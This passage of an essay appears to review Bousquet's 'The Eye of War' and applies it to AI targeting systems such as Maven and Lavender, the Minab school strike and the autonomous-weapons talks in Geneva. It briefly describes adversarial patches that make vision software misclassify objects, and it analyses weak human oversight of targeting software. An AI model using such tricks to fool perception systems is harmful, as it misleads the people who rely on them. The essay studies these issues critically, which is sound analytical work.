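Feuer complained that Bousquet says too little about what these technologies cannot do. She granted that he calls the search for a perfect weapon a "quixotic quest", but wanted more on its systematic blind spots. Her example was the American bombing of a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Afghanistan in 2015, which killed more than 40 people.

Bousquet discusses the limits of military perception under the heading of hiding. Each new sensor prompts a way of defeating it. When radar made much visual camouflage useless, engineers shaped aircraft to return weaker echoes. A pilot can release a flare to draw off a heat-seeking missile. According to Bousquet, a more fundamental response is to move the fight into jungles, mountains or cities, to scatter, and finally to blend into the civilian population. He expects this to turn military surveillance on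 domestic societies, as states search for enemies among their own citizens. Feuer objected that guerrillas hid among civilians long before drones, and quoted Mao Zedong's 1937 line about fish in the sea. The objection counts against the tactic's novelty, but it supports Bousquet's view that hiding is a lasting limit on the martial gaze.

Machine vision has brought new decoys. In experiments that Huelss describes, a printed patch beside a banana made software classify the fruit as a toaster, and small markings on a stop sign caused errors although any driver could still read it. These tricks exploit how software labels what the sensor records, without interfering with the sensor itself. They come from research on civilian systems, and physical conditions make them harder to carry out in the field.

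In Ukraine, jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Ukrainian forces have responded with software that locks on to a target and flies the drone the last few hundred metres without the pilot, according to Vision of Humanity (2026), a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace. De Roucy Rochegonde (2026) reports that in June 2026 the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy disclosed that fully autonomous systems had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier, in a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. The lock-on software fits Bousquet's pattern well, since jamming, a defence against remote control, encouraged armies to move perception into the weapon.

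None of this explains Feuer's example, in which an army bombs a hospital whose staff were not trying to conceal anything. Hiding explains only why an army misses enemies who conceal themselves.

### Maven and the school at Minab

The same gap appears in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, an AI decision-support system made by Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon effort. The project's leader, Jack Shanahan, wanted to spare analysts from having to "stare at a video screen for 11 hours at a time". According to Vision of Humanity, the present system classifies objects in imagery and other data, gives each detection a confidence score, and then suggests weapons and ranks courses of action. An officer authorises the strike or refers it to a superior for approval. In exercises, 20 soldiers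 with Maven did work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. The army then set a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds.

Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a primary school in the town of Minab, and several news organisations concluded that the strike was most likely American. Vision of Humanity says 175 people died, most of them schoolgirls aged 7 to 12, while Newsweek counts about 120 children among the victims. The school had once shared a compound with a Revolutionary Guards base, but the two had been separate since 2016. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

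Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, and it remains unconfirmed whether Maven played any part in the strike. These explanations could all be true, since software can work as intended and still pass on a label that was correct in 2015 but has since become outdated.

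*The Eye of War* came out eight years before the Minab strike, so this reading applies Bousquet's categories and is not his own view. If the intelligence was outdated, the failure lay in imaging and mapping. The stored coordinates would still have been exact, but the observation behind them was out of date. A sharper camera would have helped only if someone had used it to look again. If officials also ignored warnings, the case resembles Lieutenant Chéry's flight over the Ardennes in 1940, when an army received correct information but did not act on it.

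Speed does not by itself prevent an armed force from checking its targets. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but spending ten minutes on each would have taken about 167 hours of work, or seven people on duty around the clock. A force that can hit a thousand targets in a day can spare that many people. Its commanders decide whether to use the time that software saves to check targets or to strike more of them.

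## Who controls the weapon: Bousquet, the campaigners and his critics

Campaigners against autonomous weapons want international law to guarantee meaningful human control. By this they mean that people should keep enough understanding of a use of force, and enough power over it, to be responsible for it. Bousquet sympathises with their wish for limits but thinks they may misdiagnose the problem. Their demand assumes a person who stands outside the weapon, sees the situation independently and then decides. By his account, nobody has held that position for a long time, because the assemblage already shapes what the person approving a strike sees and can do.

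This doubt follows from his account of perspective. Renaissance geometry seemed to give people command of the visible world, but it also made the observer one more object in measurable space. In *The Eye of War*, Bousquet questions whether control ever "issued straightforwardly from a sovereign human subject" (quoted in Oliver Belcher's review for Society and Space). If he is right, a ban on autonomous weapons could succeed completely and change little, because the officers approving every strike would still rely on what software showed them.

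Bousquet does not conclude that people are powerless. Hall quotes his hope that studying the machine closely will give "a truer sense of the potential and limits of our agency within it". The practical question is how much of that agency a rule could protect.

### The case for a rule

The lawyers' case starts from the need for a person to answer for an unlawful strike, since a court cannot try a machine. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues for meaningful human control in the US Department of Defense and cites the view that a human in the loop helps to ensure "an actual person is accountable". That person does not have to be an independent observer. Courts hold drivers responsible for running someone over, even though drivers depend on mirrors, road signs and speedometers that other people designed.

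Control can also take the form of limits set before anyone launches the weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed restricting the kinds of target an autonomous weapon may attack, how long it may operate, and over what area. Suppose a weapon searches for tanks across an area *A* that holds *ρ* civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and its software mistakes a fraction *e* of them for tanks. The expected number of false targets is

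*N = ρ × A × e*.

If there are 20 vehicles per square kilometre and the weapon mistakes one in 200 for a target, it will find about ten false targets when searching 100 square kilometres, but an average of only 0.1 when searching one. A time limit also reduces the number of false targets, because new vehicles keep arriving during the search. This calculation does not depend on how clearly an operator sees the target.

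This is a good but incomplete answer to Bousquet. Whoever sets the limits must know how many civilians are in the area, and relies on the same maps and intelligence as the rest of the system to find out. If those are out of date, as they reportedly were at Minab, a small search area can still contain a school. The limits do at least move the decision to a time when people can check the records without a target about to escape.

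The law of war judges commanders by the information reasonably available to them at the time. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that targeting software filters and frames that information, which makes errors harder to detect. An officer who saw only a confident recommendation may therefore have a better defence than one who saw the contradictory evidence. Some lawyers have thus reached a diagnosis close to Bousquet's, though they want to repair the rules.

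### The talks in Geneva

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that also bans blinding lasers. Its review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". Halfway through it, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

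They did not get negotiations on a new protocol, because governments could not agree to start them. On 20 November the conference decided that its expert group would go on drafting rules until 2028 and recommend whether the rules should be legally binding, according to a report in the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so a large majority cannot overrule a few opponents.

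The talks concern autonomous weapons, not AI decision-support systems. In the Democracy Now! interview *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called this separation "pretty superficial in practice", citing automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it. An officer who approves every recommendation this way is not exercising judgement. The evidence on how often officers do this is mixed.

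### Lavender and the twenty-second review

The best-known case is Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly rated Gaza's residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds.

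The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described the software as a database that helped analysts cross-reference intelligence. An article in the legal magazine *JUSTICE* maintains that AI has not changed the army's principle that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. An approval that takes the reported 20 seconds can still satisfy that principle, which is the problem with requiring only that a person approve. But the figure comes from insiders' recollections, and without the system's logs, outsiders cannot tell how typical it was or how often officers refused approval.

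*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, provides contrary evidence. Researchers rebuilt the interface of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. According to the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially where a strike would do heavy collateral damage. If anything, participants trusted the system too little. When it explained its recommendations, they were less averse to them and evaluated them more thoughtfully.

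The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield* also casts doubt on the idea that people automatically defer to AI. It put participants through realistic simulations of decisions to use lethal force, and its findings suggest that people may not always take the tool's data into account at all.

These results are evidence against the view that officers simply approve whatever the system recommends. They are weaker evidence against Bousquet, whose claim is more about what people get to see than whether they obey. The explanations that made the Israeli participants more trusting came from the system itself, so they could improve an officer's reasoning without giving the officer an independent view of the target. Study volunteers also know that researchers are watching them, and they do not have several hundred more names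 waiting for review.

The queue of targets matters because software does more than influence human judgement. It can also increase the scale and speed at which armies find and attack lawful targets, a distinction drawn in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2026). If sceptical officers rejected half of a list of 37,000 people, they would still have approved 18,500. Better judgement about each name does not limit the length of the list, which somebody else decides.

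### A fictional strike and some real ones

Much of an officer's view is settled before a recommendation appears. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive study published in July 2026 by the civilian-harm monitor Airwars with the AI Now Institute, follows a fictional strike through six stages: sensors and data, surveillance, intelligence and identification, selection, strike, and assessment.

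Software scanning satellite images has flagged twelve sites in a month, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The army logs every phone that enters the area. One phone sends a text, and software translates part of it as "launching soon", which triggers an emergency procedure. The analyst cannot read the dialect and the duty translator is unavailable. The system matches the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo and scores his likelihood of belonging to the enemy army at seven out of ten, the threshold for treating someone as a member.

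The analyst has three minutes to review the reasons for the score, which include machine-translated social media posts, six calls to enemy soldiers and three journeys past a base. About 30 per cent of the suspect's Facebook contacts belong to the enemy army, which might be unremarkable in a town at war. The analyst skips the rest of the evidence and confirms the score. Command signs off and sends a drone, whose software labels four people loading trucks as "military-aged males" from their size and gait. The analyst then urges a strike before the convoy leaves.

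Each later judgement rests on earlier ones that nobody has checked. If five successive judgements were each right nine times in ten, and their errors were independent, all five would be right only 59 per cent of the time. In *Человек в контуре — только на бумаге*, the Russian technology writer Antipov (2026) says the later stages add other risks, since jamming can degrade the models that attacking drones use and software can misjudge the damage afterwards.

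Antipov's headline, that AI runs four of the six stages, overstates the finding reported beneath it. The finding comes from a book on American military AI and covers only some operations, in which people took part directly in two stages and partly supervised a third, while the other three ran automatically. The absent translator and the three-minute limit in Christo's story were chosen for the scenario, so the study can show how a person might gradually lose control while present at every important decision, but not how often this happens.

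Khlaaf describes an Israeli language model that took an Arabic word for "payment" to mean "payload", which put people on a target list. Someone caught that mistake, so checking can work when there is time for it. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) describes the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Project Maven's software detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, who said they were farm labourers driving home. The US military rejected his claim.

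A person made that decision, but without the software the vehicle might have gone unnoticed. This is close to what Bousquet means by an assemblage shaping action. The lawyers' rules could also apply, since the commander was identifiable and had to judge whether the vehicle was hostile.

Responsibility is harder to establish when nobody records what the software contributed. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a US military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether specific strikes had used AI. If that is true, investigators may be able to find out who approved a strike but not why the target looked legitimate. Khlaaf says such systems often serve to "launder accountability", which she would place with the people who design them and choose to deploy them.

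Peter Bovet Emanuel is a lieutenant colonel who designs decision-support tools himself. His thesis, *Exploring decision advantages*, concerns the use of AI to make targeting faster, more precise and more efficient. He built two decision-support models for it, and the arms company Saab applied for a patent on the technology in one of them, according to Swedish Defence University's *Innovative AI research about military decision support* (2023). He doubts that humans will keep the final decision, and his doubt carries some weight because he wants these tools to work. He also calls for more research into how they affect command authority. Measuring speed and precision would not answer that question, because a tool may improve a decision while leaving less of it to the officer.

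### What drives automation

If officers are losing control, someone or something else may be gaining it. Katharine Hall, who published her article on drone strikes as Katharine Hall Kindervater, sees the drone as fulfilling a human wish for mastery, whereas Bousquet sees people as dominated by what they made.

Hall warns that too much attention to machines displacing people can hide both how "we are actively participating" in building this way of war and the chance to build something else. The Airwars story supports her, since people set the threshold at seven and the review time at three minutes, and could have chosen nine and thirty. Bousquet can reply that this is a poor sort of mastery if the people in charge cannot tell which of their strikes involved AI. But that ignorance is also partly a choice, since a military can decide to keep records.

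Hall also objects that Bousquet leaves out racial violence, which she sees as often a key driver of this history. The fate of his human subject, who loses command of the martial gaze, might look very different from that perspective, because people who live under drones never had that command.

Belcher questions who drives events in Bousquet's history. He credits the book with avoiding a story of inevitable progress, but finds its talk of unfolding "general sociotechnical dispositions" vague and calls its account a "weak" technological determinism. In his view, Bousquet says too little about military contractors, the profit motive, and people who resisted technologically superior armies. In Indochina, Viet Minh fighters routinely cut the telegraph wires that linked French outposts. The United States responded by developing radio equipment that wire cutters could not disable, and in 1950–51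 it gave the French army 3,500 radio sets.

Bousquet's reply to his commentators came out in 2019, before this review, so any answer to it has to be inferred from his stated method. A machinic history moves between a device and its setting, and an assemblage includes institutions, so his account could include a company's accounts or a guerrilla's wire cutters. He also gives opponents a part in technological change, since the martial gaze develops in response to the obstacles they create. But cutting a wire is sabotage, and "hiding" is the wrong term for it. The method allows for Belcher's evidence, but the book makes too little use of such evidence.

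Recent history supports Belcher on contractors. A serving officer's doctoral research led to a patent application by an arms company. Google, the main partner in Project Maven, withdrew in 2018 after protests, and Palantir took its place. The project survived because another company wanted the work and the Pentagon was willing to pay. A government can influence both through its budget and contracts, so the project's survival need not be a sign of inexorable logic.

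### Changing course

Hall asked Bousquet how people might change course. She did not claim to have the answer, but suggested starting with the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza, who rejected the idea that nature exists for human use. Spinoza noticed that the sun looks about two hundred feet away, even to someone who knows the true distance. Similarly, an analyst looking at a targeting screen may know that risk scores are often wrong and still see a man with a score of seven as dangerous.

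Bousquet answered that there are "no quick fixes". He thought that perhaps only a radical change in how people relate to the world would be enough, and he was not optimistic about one. Philosophers have criticised the modern drive for mastery for decades, he noted, and Spinoza is already more fashionable than Descartes, but this has had no visible effect on weapons. He expected little more from art. One of his examples was #NotABugSplat, a project that laid a giant portrait of a child in a Pakistani field for drone operators to see. He also pointed out that seventeenth-century Dutch painting and the baroque offered other ways of seeing but did not stop the development of military perception.

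Hiding was the one countermeasure he thought effective. He ended with Deleuze's advice that there is no need for fear or hope, "but only to look for new weapons".

A policymaker can do little with that. Concealment is a tactic for people under attack, and it also helps the fighters the policymaker's own forces are looking for. By Bousquet's account, it leads to better sensors too. It does not help someone like Christo, whose phone and acquaintances look suspicious although he may have nothing to conceal.

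Bousquet's diagnosis is more useful than his advice. If the assemblage shapes the operator, rules should cover the assemblage as well as the operator's final approval. A defence ministry could set the score at which software may propose a person as a target, a minimum time for review, and a cap on how many targets one officer may approve in a shift. It could also require evidence that did not pass through the same software, and a record of every strike that involved AI. Named officials would make these decisions in advance and could answer for them.

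A government could adopt these limits alone, without a treaty, but it would worry about an enemy that rejected them and struck faster. In Bousquet's history, this rivalry keeps pushing armies towards the next device. The ban on blinding lasers shows that governments can sometimes agree to stop, although they did so before armies relied on the weapon. Armies already use targeting software in war, and the experts in Geneva have until 2028 to finish a text that may not cover such software.
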